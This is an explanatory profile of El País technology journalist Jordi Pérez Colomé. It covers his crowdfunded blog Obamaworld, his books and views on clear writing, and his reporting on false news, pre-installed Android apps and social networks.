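# Jordi Pérez Colomé, technology journalist at El País

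## What did Jordi Pérez Colomé do before he joined El País?

Before covering technology for El País, Jordi Pérez Colomé wrote about international politics for years on Obamaworld, a blog he ran alone and funded partly with money from readers.

### Studies, teaching and El Ciervo

He has degrees in journalism and Italian philology and a master's in international relations, according to *Jordi Pérez Colomé*, a profile last updated in March 2022 on the website of the CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. The profile says he has taught at several universities, including the University of Barcelona and Pompeu Fabra, also in Barcelona. He also taught in the Faculty of Communication Sciences at a third Barcelona university, the Universitat Internacional de Catalunya, which reported one of his prizes as faculty news. The CCCB profile also lists the Carlos III University of Madrid, where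 he taught while at El País.

He also worked at El Ciervo, a cultural review. When Vilà (2011), in *Decir cosas en cada frase es mucho más difícil que enrollarse*, interviewed him for the Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia that March, he was the magazine's deputy director and spent his working days editing other people's texts. UIC, writing about a prize he won in 2014, calls him its director, and CCCB calls him its former director. He probably moved up from deputy to director between 2011 and 2014 and had left by 2022.

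Obamaworld was never Pérez Colomé's only occupation, at least up to 2014. The blog's accounts look alarming if one mistakes them for his whole income.

### How Obamaworld paid its way

Pérez Colomé probably started his blog, Obamaworld, in 2010, though CCCB dates it to 2008. The 2010 date comes from *L'entorn en línia actual ofereix nous nínxols laborals als periodistes*, a 2014 article by Carrillo in Capçalera, the magazine of the Catalan journalists' association. Carrillo talked to him for the article and counts four years of patient work on the blog before the spring of 2014. This account is also closer to the events than CCCB's. The 2008 date may mark the start of his writing about Obama rather than of the blog. By March 2011 he had published a book on Obama's presidential campaign, which must be the one that ended in November 2008, so he was evidently writing about Obama before 2010.

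He had no business plan. He told Carrillo that he began without much idea of what the blog could add to the news available in Spain, and talked about international politics because he liked to. He said he also wanted to make himself known and get work from the established media. The work didn't come, or didn't come soon enough, and he concluded that he would have to be an "autofreelance", his word for a freelancer who commissions himself. "I decide what I do, where I go and how much I pay myself," he said.

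He also thought he had spotted a gap in newspaper coverage. In his view, newspapers covered slow and very complicated stories such as Iran, Gaza or Ukraine by reporting what had happened the day before, and their correspondents on the ground looked mostly at palaces, parliaments and bombings. A blogger with the time and money to travel could cover them differently. He could find the time himself, but he needed his readers' help to pay for the flights.

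Pérez Colomé wrote the blog without pay and gradually built up a regular readership. When he wanted to report from abroad, he asked those readers to fund the trip through crowdfunding. They paid for the travel and research for his reporting on elections in the United States, and for a trip to Israel. He wrote posts for the blog from these trips, and the longer material could go into short e-books, which he sold. The posts and books built his reputation, which brought him consulting work for companies and teaching at universities. He compared the process to building a castle very slowly.

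Alongside the campaigns for particular trips, Obamaworld carried a standing notice that it depended on its readers for support, asking those who liked the site and could afford it to contribute. Guallar (2013) quotes the notice in *Prensa digital en 2011-2012*, a survey of the Spanish online press.

In February 2013 the blogger Manuel Álvarez López reposted an appeal from a journalist, probably Pérez Colomé, who wanted 2,500 euros for a reporting trip. After commissions and the cost of rewards for contributors, the journalist expected to have about 2,000 euros for flights, lodging and transport. If the campaign reached 3,500 euros, the trip would include Egypt and the parliamentary elections announced there for April. If Egypt postponed the vote, the journalist would still go to Cairo in the spring. The attribution to Pérez Colomé is an inference. The funding method and the kind of subject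 match his other work, and the same post credits him by name for a video about Syria.

The appeal ran on Verkami, a Spanish crowdfunding platform that opened in early 2011. Susana Pérez, writing for the Catalan journalists' association, explains the rules. The journalist sets a target of at least 800 euros and has forty days to reach it. If the pledges fall short, nobody pays. If they reach the target, Verkami keeps 5% and the bank takes 1.3% to 1.45% for processing the cards. On 2,500 euros, these fees come to about 160 euros, so the journalist in the appeal must have set aside about 340 for rewards. Roughly a fifth of the readers' money would therefore have gone to fees and rewards rather than the trip.

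### What the blog earned in 2013

Carrillo printed Obamaworld's accounts for 2013, when it brought in about 6,390 euros. Crowdfunding supplied 4,690 of that, books 1,262, and PayPal payments 440. The PayPal money presumably came from readers responding to the notice on the site.

That is a little over 530 euros a month, but even this overstates his earnings. Nearly three quarters of the total was crowdfunding that readers gave so he could travel, and much of it must have been spent on the trips. Without it, the blog, which had won a national prize the year before, brought in 1,702 euros, or about 142 a month.

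The books could not have closed the gap. eCícero, the small digital publisher behind his e-book on Iran, gave its titles away or sold them for less than three euros. To earn all of his 1,262 euros in book income from sales at that price, he would have had to sell more than 420 copies, even if the publisher took no share. The 440 euros suggest that regular readers were much more willing to pay for a trip with a date and a destination than for continuing costs such as the upkeep of a website or a blogger's rent.

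He did about average among Spanish journalists who asked the public for money. Susana Pérez counted 37 journalism projects that had reached their target on Verkami, raising 236,000 euros between them, or about 6,400 each. Obamaworld's total income for 2013 was roughly the same as that average. The large sums went to groups with a political following. In *La audiencia como promotora de la innovación periodística a través del crowdfunding*, a study of 86 journalism projects on the same platform, Cabrera found that the two biggest campaigns, for the publications La Directa and Más Público, each raised just over 33,000 euros. The political debate programme La Tuerka asked for 6,000 and got 19,585. Of the 64 projects that succeeded, 22 centred on a social or community cause, the largest group in the study. One person's foreign reporting had no such following, and would probably have struggled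 to raise as much however good it was.

The accounts give only a partial picture. They cover a single year with no US presidential election, the subject that had given the blog its name. They also leave out his teaching and consultancy work, which the blog had helped him get and which may well have paid better than the blog did. Carrillo concluded that digital ventures like Pérez Colomé's don't earn enough to amount to a salary, but that they can bring a journalist a community of readers, a reputation and often a short cut to other jobs. Fernando García Mongay, who ran eCícero, told Carrillo that there was a model but no business.

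Obamaworld covered Pérez Colomé's reporting expenses but hardly any of his labour, though it worked rather well in making him known as a journalist.

Jobs in the established media were scarce in those years, which helps to explain why journalists started their own outlets. Guallar cites a count by the Spanish federation of press associations of 3,923 media jobs lost in 2012, up to 26 December. El País was among the companies that cut staff. Guallar describes the spread of *micromedios*, his term for online outlets run by one person or a handful of people, often because the established media had no room for them. Most covered a town or a neighbourhood. He picked out Obamaworld because it covered the world, and he thought it an excellent example of the type, ambitious in its subjects and close to its readers.

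### Was it the first crowdfunding of its kind in Spain?

CCCB says he used the blog to run "the first crowdfunding in Spain" for reporting on the Arab Spring uprisings. This may mean only that he was the first person in Spain to crowdfund coverage of those uprisings, or it may be the much bigger claim that his was the first crowdfunded journalism in Spain.

The dates support the more modest claim, that he was among the first. The Arab uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010. According to Susana Pérez, the Spanish platform that pioneered crowdfunding for culture had appeared only in 2010, and Verkami opened in the first weeks of the revolts or soon after. Anyone in Spain who crowdfunded coverage of the uprisings in 2011 would have been among the first, because there had been very little time for anyone to do it earlier.

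Confirmation is harder to find. Guallar had good reason to mention it if Obamaworld was the first, but presents it only as a fine example of crowdfunded journalism. Cabrera's study names dozens of projects and not the blog, but this is weak evidence either way because she sampled a single platform between November 2013 and January 2014, and sorted the projects by money, subject, format and geographical reach, not by who came first. Carrillo's list of reader-funded trips includes the United States and Israel but none of the countries where the revolts took place. The Egyptian leg in the 2013 appeal, if the appeal was his, came two years after the fall of Hosni Mubarak. The modest version of the claim is plausible but so far rests on CCCB's word. The only support for the bigger version is an ambiguous sentence.

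### The books

CCCB credits him with six books, very probably the same six that UIC names in its report on the 2014 prize: *Adiós, Gongtan*, *En la campaña de Obama*, *Cómo escribir claro*, *El país esquizofrénico*, *Un Estado y medio* ("A State and a Half") and *La historia de tres campañas* ("The Story of Three Campaigns"). *Un Estado y medio* is most likely about Israel and the Palestinians, given its title and the trip that his readers financed. *La historia de tres campañas* is presumably about elections.

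He wrote eight books, including two with the journalist Eva Domínguez. The count of six omits those two, perhaps because he shared the authorship.

| Book | Date | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adiós, Gongtan* | before March 2011 | unconfirmed | an essay; Gongtan is an old river town in south-western China |
| *En la campaña de Obama* | before March 2011 | Editorial UOC | Obama's first presidential campaign |
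| *Cómo escribir claro* | 2011 | Editorial UOC | a manual on clear writing |
| *Microperiodismos* (with Domínguez) | 2012 | Editorial UOC | small online outlets run by journalists |
| *Microperiodismos. II* (with Domínguez) | 2013 | Editorial UOC | a second volume on the same theme |
| *El país esquizofrénico* | between 2012 and 2014 | eCícero | Iran |
| *Un Estado y medio* | by 2014 | unconfirmed | probably Israel |
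| *La historia de tres campañas* | by 2014 | unconfirmed | probably election campaigns |

*En la campaña de Obama* appeared in a series named Niberta and was also sold as a cheap Kindle edition. His third book, *Cómo escribir claro*, argues for plain, informative sentences. He told Vilà that the first version had 70 pages and that the publisher refused to print anything under 100,000 characters, so he added an epilogue of good examples and some further explanation. The published book had 92 pages.

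The book closest to his own situation was the first of the two he wrote with Domínguez. *Microperiodismos* (Pérez Colomé and Domínguez, 2012) describes how independent journalists came up with thirteen online outlets, each with a different formula, and kept them going. According to the publisher's summary, the business model was unclear and varied between outlets, but the projects' persistence and variety gave grounds for optimism. Much the same could have been said of Obamaworld. The sequel, *Microperiodismos. II* (Domínguez and Pérez Colomé, 2013), ran to 193 pages, compared with 106 for the first volume.

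*El país esquizofrénico* ("The Schizophrenic Country") opens with a meeting with a teacher and a group of Iranian schoolgirls rather than with politicians, which shows what he wanted from a reporting trip. By the time of Carrillo's article, it was the best-selling title at eCícero, which had started in March 2012. eCícero had more than twenty titles by then, including work by Jon Lee Anderson and Leila Guerriero, who were both much better known than he was.

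### Two prizes, Yahoo and a gap

In 2012 Pérez Colomé's blog, Obamaworld, won the José Manuel Porquet prize for digital journalism, and on 15 March that year he published a ten-point post on how to win a prize with a blog. He also received the Letras Enredadas ("Tangled Letters") award, which the CCCB dates to 2014, from iRedes, a Spanish congress on social networks. The award began as a tribute to Pedro de Miguel, who had created a blog of that name and died in 2007. According to UIC, the jury chose Pérez Colomé for how clearly he wrote about and analysed international politics on his blog and in his books.

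By then other outlets were taking his work. UIC mentions that he wrote for eldiario.es, an online newspaper launched in 2012. Yahoo then offered to host him, and from May 2014 he commented on international affairs there in a blog called World Wide Blog. Carrillo says Yahoo financed his work but doesn't say how much it paid. He had started his original blog to get paid work from other publications, and he achieved that after four years of collecting donations.

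It is unclear how long the Yahoo blog lasted or what he did after it. The next firm date is April 2017, when the cultural magazine Letras Libres (2017) invited him to discuss the state of journalism with Soledad Gallego-Díaz, a former deputy editor of El País, and Eduardo Suárez, then a contributor to the American broadcaster Univisión. It introduced him as the creator of Obamaworld and a journalist at El País. That leaves almost three years in which he may have worked for another newsroom. El Español, an online newspaper launched in 2015, would be an obvious candidate. Neither CCCB nor Letras Libres places him there, but neither mentions Yahoo either, so they may have left out other jobs.

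## What does he think good writing and good journalism are?

Pérez Colomé thinks that a text has to be clear before it can be anything else, and that writing is often unclear because the writer hasn't found out enough. He explained this in his 2011 manual, *Cómo escribir claro*, and in an interview about it with La Vanguardia. Much of what he has since said about newspapers follows from the same idea.

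### Clear writing and good writing

He told Vilà that people confuse writing well with writing clearly. He considers writing well a matter of opinion. Very elaborate fiction doesn't convince him, but he won't argue with anyone who admires a baroque style full of adjectives and metaphors. He sees clarity as a practical matter, as indispensable in laws, reports and emails as in journalism, because readers won't easily understand a text without it.

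The manual has ten rules, one to a chapter. Perlego's description of the e-book edition, *Cómo escribir claro* (2012), mentions two of them, that the reader is in charge and that if a word seems unnecessary, it surely is. The description goes further than he did in the interview. It compares obscure novelists to abstract painters, who supposedly mastered ordinary technique before looking for other ways to express themselves. On this view, clarity is the basic technique of all writing, and style comes later. That is harder to defend than the claim about usefulness, and his advice doesn't need it, because an email about a meeting has to be clear whether or not novelists should start by writing clearly.

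He thinks prose is unclear mainly because clear prose takes more work. A writer who says something in every sentence needs a lot of material to fill a page, and adjectives fill it much faster. He first said clear prose took twice the work and later, when talking about finding and checking data, three times. He described a journalist who is commissioned to write 2,000 words, has information for 400, and pads out the other 1,600. He said a reporter in Libya, where the revolt against Muammar Gaddafi had begun the month before, shouldn't write about the breeze or the white and yellow dunes. The reader needs to know that there are 200 tanks, that two people are dead, and what each side is going to do.

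He is probably right about this kind of padding, because it is easier to say three times that a city is quiet than to collect facts about it. But a well-informed reporter can also overwrite, and writing plainly doesn't make a report accurate. The figure of 200 tanks is useful only if somebody has counted them, so his advice on style depends on the quality of the reporting.

Clarity also lets people hold a speaker to account. Pérez Colomé said listeners could argue about whether Obama had told the truth because they knew what Obama had said. In his view, Spanish politicians had many speeches to give but little they wanted to say, so the public had stopped listening. Reporters picked up the politicians' habit at press conferences.

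He argued that some writers gain from being obscure, because complicated legal or academic prose shuts many people out and makes an interpreter necessary, as when someone needs a lawyer to understand a ruling. The book cites a new American law on clearer drafting, presumably the Plain Writing Act of 2010, though that act covers federal agencies' letters, forms and notices, not statutes. His argument explains who benefits from difficult texts better than it explains why people write them. Lawyers repeat old formulas partly because courts have already ruled on what they mean, and plainer wording could start a new dispute, though the person who receives the ruling still can't read it. He made exceptions for irony and for coded writing under a dictatorship, but thought it absurd to disguise the meaning in 80% of texts, a figure that must be a guess.

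### The meeting at seven

He told Vilà that the passive voice shows timidity. His example was *la reunión ha sido convocada a las siete* ("the meeting has been called for seven"), where *la reunión es a las siete* ("the meeting is at seven") would do. To him, the passive sounds like an excuse, as if the writer were saying that other people called the meeting and that he is only writing it down and isn't to blame.

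For most readers *es a las siete* is better because it gives the hour in fewer words. It also avoids an ambiguity, since *convocada a las siete* can mean that the call went out at seven. A careful writer would put *convocada para las siete*.

But *ha sido convocada* also means that somebody called the meeting, which *es a las siete* leaves out. This sometimes matters. Flat owners in a Spanish building can challenge decisions made at a meeting that wasn't properly called, so the minutes should record the call. Linguists have defended the passive because it lets a writer report an action when the person who did it is unknown or irrelevant.

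His replacement doesn't name anyone either. A writer who wanted to take responsibility would write, in the active voice, *he convocado la reunión para las siete*, "I have called the meeting for seven". If the boss who called the meeting writes *ha sido convocada*, the passive may well be an evasion, but an assistant who writes it to pass on the notice is being accurate, because other people called the meeting.

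He may have noticed the tone of an office circular rather than timidity. Spanish speakers seldom use the passive with *ser* in conversation, and would more naturally say *han convocado la reunión*, with an unnamed "they". Some people write *ha sido convocada* because they think a notice should sound like that. He offered Vilà no evidence for the link with timidity beyond the example. His advice to avoid the construction in a job application is sound, but an employer who took every passive as a sign of shyness would misjudge many applicants.

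### Foreign news and the agenda

Pérez Colomé applied his rule about facts to foreign news when he complained to Carrillo in 2014 about day-by-day coverage of long conflicts. He had made much the same point about Libya in 2011, saying that it takes little work to report what Obama, Hillary Clinton and Gaddafi have said, and far more to find out how many soldiers the Libyan army has, how many oil wells there are and who controls them.

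He gave no figures to support the complaint, and a daily paper has good reason to report yesterday's events, since readers who have followed a war from the start mainly need the latest news. But readers who come to it late need the background, which a series of daily reports won't give them.

Soledad Gallego-Díaz defended the old newspapers in Letras Libres' *El periodismo y sus enemigos* (2017), the round table that also included Eduardo Suárez. She said an ordinary citizen would never worry about South Sudan unprompted. Traditional papers brought it to people's attention, and those who bought them in print saw the headline even if they skipped the story. She said new digital outlets can't afford that work. Pérez Colomé doubted that Spaniards had been any more interested ten years earlier, or that people who saw the headline knew what was happening there. He thought the share of well-informed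 Spaniards was fairly stable, or rising with education, whatever journalists did. Neither gave figures. Pérez Colomé also didn't address her point about money, since people on Twitter can pass on a story from South Sudan only if somebody has paid a reporter to get it.

He was also calmer than Gallego-Díaz about the traditional media losing sole control over the agenda. With so many outlets and blogs, the big papers were no longer the only ones deciding what people discussed or correcting errors. He acknowledged that remarks about immigrants that the media wouldn't have dared to hint at in the 1980s and 1990s had become normal. Gallego-Díaz called this dangerous because it gave space to voices that would undermine solidarity. Pérez Colomé said he would rather not hear some of those voices, but preferred them in the open, where people could answer with arguments. He didn't know what else to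 do about them and expected the answer to take years.

### Headlines, reading time and the technologists

By 2017 newsrooms could see how many people opened each story and how long they stayed. Suárez described editors watching these figures on Chartbeat, an audience-measurement service. They know that yesterday's omelette recipe got 200% more visits than today's story about South Sudan in the same slot.

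Gallego-Díaz blamed journalists for letting technologists dominate them instead of saying, "Your trade is one thing and mine is another." Pérez Colomé wanted the two trades to work together more closely, and gave headline tests as an example. A journalist writes two headlines, and the technical staff show each to a different group of 5,000 readers. The paper keeps the headline that gets more clicks. He said this helped him because he wanted people to read his first line, and online they have to click to reach it.

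A test of this size can separate a strong headline from a weak one, but not two similar ones. If 2% of readers click, a headline shown to 5,000 readers gets 100 clicks, and chance will often move that count by ten either way. The rival headline would need about 130 clicks before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference, so a newsroom learns very little about which headline is better from a result of 108 to 100.

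Gallego-Díaz pointed out that the headline might not match the text. Pérez Colomé answered that reading time would show this, because tricked readers leave within ten seconds. He said the figure has to stay above 60%, presumably of the time a full reading would take. This fits what he told Vilà in 2011, that the aim of writing is to get the reader to the end.

Measuring reading time helps against crude clickbait, but it only counts people who click. In the example above, 4,900 of the 5,000 readers see only the headline. If the headline misleads them, they leave misinformed and the reading time stays the same. Readers who open the story may also leave early because a clear first paragraph told them all they wanted to know.

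He conceded part of Gallego-Díaz's larger point. He said that anyone who has to report so many million clicks at the end of the month will be tempted by the omelette, because otherwise a boss who is more manager than editor will ask why the numbers have dropped. Better cooperation with engineers won't remove that pressure, but it can improve the stories. His stronger example of this was Kiko Llaneras, an engineer he often worked with, whose charts could cut a text from eight paragraphs to four, one or none. Gallego-Díaz agreed that data visualisation was marvellous, but her objection was about who decides what goes at the top of the page, and he answered it mostly by describing useful tools.

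### Subscriptions and advertisers

He thought subscriptions offered a way out of the omelette problem. Outlets that charged from the tenth article onwards were beginning to measure which stories made people subscribe, and a story with many visits might persuade nobody. He believed the media had to risk some form of subscription, however flexible, or the business wouldn't work. But by his count a Spanish paper had nineteen close rivals, so it would need at least fifteen things a month that interested a million Spaniards and that people could read nowhere else. He considered this much more an editorial problem than a managerial one, and said it would mean changing how newsrooms work.

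Gallego-Díaz cited research by Julia Cagé and colleagues showing that an exclusive appears in other media within minutes. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on scoops. Pérez Colomé had already said that he didn't mean only scoops, and Suárez added that a rival can rehash a 3,000-word profile but can't reproduce the original. The stories worth paying for would then tend to be slow and expensive to produce, rather like those from the trips that Obamaworld's readers had funded. El País eventually took the course he recommended. Gallego-Díaz became its editor in 2018, and the paper began charging online readers in 2020, shortly before she left the post.

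Pérez Colomé described commercial pressure as subtler than censorship. Journalists know that somebody may phone them, and this affects which details they leave out more than what they publish. Putting a company's name on the front page probably has consequences for advertising, he said. He named no company or story, so his remark is evidence of how the pressure feels to a journalist, but not of how often it changes coverage.

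Gallego-Díaz had some grounds for her view. American film distributors once asked El País to replace its critic, Ángel Fernández-Santos. The editor refused, and the distributors withdrew their advertising. The paper ran no film advertisements for six months, until the distributors came back, and Fernández-Santos stayed on as critic until he died. She thought that by 2017 only small outlets could afford to refuse advertisers in this way. If she was right, a large paper has more reason than before to leave a name out.

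Such omissions don't fit well with his theory of writing. In 2011 he said that the first paragraph shows whether a journalist is sincere and has something important to explain. Readers can notice padding but not a missing company name, and the sentences around the omission may be perfectly clear.

### What has changed since 2017

At the round table he said that he would have liked to work as a journalist in the earlier period, but that as a reader he preferred the present. His taste in writing has hardly changed since. In *Un mapa sobre derechos digitales para no naufragar en internet*, Pérez Colomé (2025) recommends fourteen books, podcasts and screen works on digital rights. He likes Nicole Perlroth's book on the trade in software flaws for its practical cases, and Karen Hao's on OpenAI for making a complex story understandable. He writes that Jonathan Dee's novel *Sugar Street* is not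 extraordinary but very illustrative, so he still judges a book's quality separately from its usefulness. He has become less strict with his own adjectives. He calls the mess of data trading and manipulative algorithms online a "galimatías perverso" ("perverse gibberish"), a phrase he might have cut when he wrote his 2011 manual.

In his weekly newsletter for El País, he writes about technology's social consequences and, as he puts it, almost never about gadgets. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *La tecnología que cambia vidas*, lists an undated issue headed "Buenas noticias, madres y padres" ("Good news, mothers and fathers"). That heading may get people to open the email, but it leaves out the news, which is hard to reconcile with saying something in every sentence.

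Artificial intelligence can now do some of what his manual teaches. Pérez Colomé (2023), in *Influencia de la IA en el periodismo*, found that ChatGPT wrote Spanish without errors and could summarise and edit precisely. It imitated Spanish writers only moderately well, though its attempt at a football report in the style of the columnist Francisco Umbral amazed him. His 2011 argument implies that a journalist's value now lies even more in finding and checking facts, which he had said took triple the work.

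He sounded less hopeful in 2025 than in 2017. In 2017 he called the state of the media a disaster but expected the media to come out stronger, and he thought even false news would more or less sort itself out. Writing in 2025 about harassment, disinformation and polarisation on Twitter, he concluded that people will always fight over these things, that any solution is temporary, and that nobody notices until it is too late.

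## What has he reported on at El País?

At El País, Pérez Colomé has reported on false news, social networks, artificial intelligence and the data that phones collect about their owners. He came to these subjects from covering politics, and much of his work still involves it.

### From politics to technology

He joined El País after moving to Yahoo in 2014. He had probably been at the paper for some months by the Letras Libres round table of April 2017, because by then he often worked with Kiko Llaneras and had already investigated Spain's false-news sites.

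Technology probably became his main subject in 2017 or 2018. The false-news investigation was as much about politics as about the internet, but by March 2019 he was writing at length about Android phone software. The CCCB listed him as a technology reporter in 2022.

He was still at El País in mid-2026. In its author biography for *El vuelco* (Pérez Colomé and González-Bailón, 2026), a book about social networks, the publisher Deusto describes him as a specialist in technology and international politics who analyses the digital transformation and its effects on society. It adds that he has taught and still teaches at five Spanish universities but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether he still teaches at Carlos III, as he did in 2022. The only prizes it lists are the two from 2012 and 2014, which were for earlier work rather than technology reporting.

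### False news and the people who want it

Pérez Colomé told Letras Libres that some people publish false news to promote an ideology and others to get traffic, often with humor. He said the ideological sites in Spain had little public impact, but some drew two or three million unique users a month. When he and his colleagues looked up the most visited content about each party or political leader in 2016, they always found at least one false story. Journalists hadn't noticed, and he wondered whether they were living in a parallel reality.

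Two or three million is 4% to 6% of Spain's population at the time, though the true share was probably smaller. Someone who visits a site on both a phone and a laptop usually counts as two unique users, and Spanish-language sites also have readers in Latin America. The finding about parties and leaders is more worrying, because it compares false stories with everything else people read on the same subject. But he didn't say whether a false item on a list of popular stories was at the top or near the bottom.

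He was careful about what counted as false news. The purest kind, he said, came from two guys on a sofa in Macedonia or California who write two absurd paragraphs under a big headline and get half a million clicks. Breitbart, the right-wing American site, was harder to classify because it mixed fairly good information with fairly toxic information. Since the 1990s, the Drudge Report, another American site, had taken reasonable stories from papers such as The New York Times and given them conservative headlines. A fact-checker can quickly debunk the absurd paragraphs but can't do much about a slanted headline on a true story.

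He doubted that any of this had won Donald Trump the 2016 election. In his view, false stories reached people who were already going to vote for Trump, wanted to believe them and thought the big media were protecting Hillary Clinton. He didn't think the stories tricked Clinton's supporters into deserting her. He was more or less optimistic and expected the problem to sort itself out.

Later American research supports him on who reads false news. Grinberg and colleagues (Science, 2019) studied a sample of registered voters on Twitter during the 2016 campaign and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of the exposure to false-news sources. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) tracked Americans' web browsing that autumn and found that the fifth of the public with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites. But they also estimated that 44% of adults had visited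 such a site at least once, far more than a committed fringe. Both studies are about the United States, where the sites were bigger business than in Spain.

Neither study rules out that false stories affect people who are already convinced. Eduardo Suárez raised this problem at the round table, though not as a criticism of Pérez Colomé. He said that Republican voters had reversed their views on free trade and Russia, and that Breitbart had helped to pull older conservative media away from the mainstream. Those voters might never have voted for Clinton, but their beliefs changed, and so did what their party could offer them. Pérez Colomé's argument is about how people vote and doesn't address these changes.

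His optimism has held up less well. In 2017 the interviewer asked whether Spain had less false news because it had no far right, and he replied that the far right hadn't yet broken through. Vox entered the Spanish parliament two years later and soon became its third-largest party. Its rise removed one reason to expect less false news in Spain, though it doesn't prove that false news increased. By 2025 he had stopped expecting lasting solutions.

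### The phone with its front door open

On 19 March, Pérez Colomé (2019) reported on a study of apps that come pre-installed on Android devices. His story appeared about two weeks before the study's official release, after El País got early access. Juan Tapiador of Carlos III University and Narseo Vallina-Rodríguez of IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, led the work. *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software* covered about 82,000 apps from 1,742 devices and 214 brands, in 130 countries.

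Earlier research on phone privacy had mostly looked at apps in Google's official store, Google Play, or at known malware. To find out what was on phones before anyone downloaded anything, the researchers wrote an app called Firmware Scanner, which copied a phone's factory software for analysis. Volunteers in 130 countries installed it, so the sample was broad, but not a random selection of phones on sale.

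Android's code is open, so any manufacturer can make its own version. Another company makes the chip, a third may handle the updates, and network operators and large retailers add their own software. A phone can come with more than 100 pre-installed apps containing hundreds of libraries, which are pieces of other companies' code, many used for advertising or tracking. Tapiador told Pérez Colomé that 91% of the pre-installed apps they had seen weren't in Google Play, where Google at least sets rules.

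Pre-installed apps may already have permission to use the microphone or the owner's location when the owner first turns on the phone, while apps from an app store have to ask. In many cases, pre-installed apps have the same powers as the operating system. Ordinary owners can't delete them, because that requires breaking the phone's built-in protection. Some of these apps contact a server and report where they are installed. Tapiador said the reports could include the phone's technical details and unique identifiers, its location, and the owner's contacts, messages and emails. The company that runs the server can then decide, for example by country, which other apps to install or which advertisements to promote. It can also change what an app does by sending an update without asking the owner.

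Data can leave a phone by a less obvious route, through what Android calls custom permissions, which let apps share data with one another. Pérez Colomé explained this with an invented programmer named Wang Sánchez, whose pre-installed app can record sound and track the phone's location. The app looks harmless because it has no internet access, but it makes its recordings available to any app that holds a certain custom permission. Later, the owner downloads a sports app that openly asks only for internet access. It also requests Wang Sánchez's custom permission, but Android doesn't show this to the owner. The sports app can now collect the recordings and send them anywhere.

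This is very good explanatory journalism. A reader who has never heard of a permission system can follow how two apps, each with harmless-looking permissions, can together eavesdrop on a phone's owner. He also compares the phone to a house. Apps from Google Play are windows that the owner opens and closes, but the phone arrives with its front door wide open, so the windows hardly matter. He starts with somebody taking a new phone out of its box and mentions the conference that had accepted the paper only several paragraphs later.

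He is less careful about separating what the researchers saw from what could happen. Tapiador said they had analysed the apps' code and behaviour and confirmed that the apps sent reports to servers. The Wang Sánchez case is only a possibility, and Pérez Colomé says so at the end of it. But he also writes that an update could make an app record conversations, take photos or read messages, and a worried reader could easily think the team had caught phones doing this. The opening describes a new Android phone of any brand as the most sophisticated surveillance machine in its owner's life. The study found a market that nobody supervised and some very intrusive apps, but it did not find that every phone spies.

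He also uses one number wrongly, or at least loosely, writing of hundreds of thousands of apps when the study covered 82,000. He may have been thinking of the more than 400,000 files the researchers collected, most of which were not apps. He once told reporters to count the tanks and forget the dunes, but he uses a lot of dramatic imagery here, including an abyss, a precipice and an underworld. The article's reference to the Wild West comes from Tapiador. Still, he tells readers plainly, as many reporters with an exclusive would not, that none of the conclusions was radically new on its own. He says the news lay in the scale, the secrecy and the apps' privileged position in the phone.

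The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, helped publicise the study and promised to present it to the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities meet. The agency later gave the paper its research prize. None of these steps required manufacturers to remove any apps. Vallina-Rodríguez had told Pérez Colomé that nobody supervised the software on phones sold in the European Union, and that checking every version of Android would be almost unworkable because of the cost.

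In June 2025 IMDEA Networks (2025) announced that Vallina-Rodríguez's group and researchers in Belgium and the Netherlands had found that Android apps, including Facebook, Instagram and several from the Russian company Yandex, were receiving data about people's web browsing without their consent. The apps listened on local ports, which pass data between programs on the same device. When someone opened a web page containing Meta's tracking code, the code could send an identifier to the Facebook app on the same phone, and the app could link the visit to a named account.

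That November, Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez announced an investigation in which Meta would have to answer to a parliamentary committee (La Moncloa, 2025). The practice had gone on for almost a year. Pérez Colomé couldn't have known about it in 2019, but his comparison now looks too kind to the apps people choose for themselves, because users' precautions didn't stop this data from getting out.

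### Social networks, and a little about AI

In 2023 he contacted Sandra González-Bailón, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, to interview her about one of her articles. What was meant to be a short conversation led to two years of exchanges and then to *El vuelco* ("The Upheaval"), she explained in *How Social Networks Reshaped Society and Politics*, an interview published by her own faculty, the Annenberg School for Communication. He often acted as her editor. She said they were both frustrated by the metaphors people use for technology, such as the "rabbit hole" that supposedly leads users to extremism, which doesn't work well in Spanish. He has used a metaphor himself, the house with the open door, but it explains a mechanism, while "rabbit hole" mostly just names one.

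According to Deusto's summary, Pérez Colomé and González-Bailón argue that networks sometimes shut people in bubbles, that algorithms radicalise people much less than is commonly believed, and that they amplify disinformation mainly where there is already demand for it. They say active minorities are the ones who change what everyone else sees. Pérez Colomé said something similar in 2017 about Trump voters who were waiting for somebody to tell them "the truth", but he now has a social scientist as co-author and much more evidence.

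Some of that evidence comes from a large academic project with Meta on the 2020 US election, in which González-Bailón took part. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, they found no significant change in the users' polarisation or political attitudes. That counts against the idea that the algorithm was steering people's opinions from week to week. The experiment couldn't measure how ten years of ranked feeds had already affected those users, or the politicians and newspapers that had learned to write for such feeds. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking during the study, which reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The comparison may therefore have made the algorithm look less harmful than it usually was.

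A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In Science in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues reported reranking people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days so that they saw more or less hostile partisan content. People who saw more of it felt colder toward the opposing party, and people who saw less felt warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the experiment was short and changed nothing except the ranking.

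The book is probably right about minorities. The Twitter figures from 2016 fit its thesis, since a tiny group passed around most of the false news. But a minority becomes influential on a network partly because the platform's ranking system rewards posts that provoke a reaction. That makes it harder to separate the blame for people and algorithms than Deusto suggests with its slogan that the loudspeakers are algorithmic but the will is human. Pérez Colomé has now published a position on the platforms he covers, which readers of his later stories about them should bear in mind.

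González-Bailón describes the book as presenting AI as the latest in a line of technologies that have changed political power over three decades. She told the Annenberg School for Communication that the two of them had relied on their own experience instead of AI agents to write it, and admitted that this may not have been the most efficient way.

The argument about human will is harder to apply to AI. On a social network, somebody has to want to write a post before an algorithm can spread it, and a small group can write only so many. With a language model, people still have to want the posts written, but the same group can produce thousands, so it needs less effort and fewer members to look like a crowd.

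Pérez Colomé's own writing on AI has been more practical. In 2023 he tested ChatGPT on a journalist's everyday tasks. He has also praised Karen Hao's book, but for its writing, so the praise isn't evidence of his views on OpenAI or the dangers of AI.
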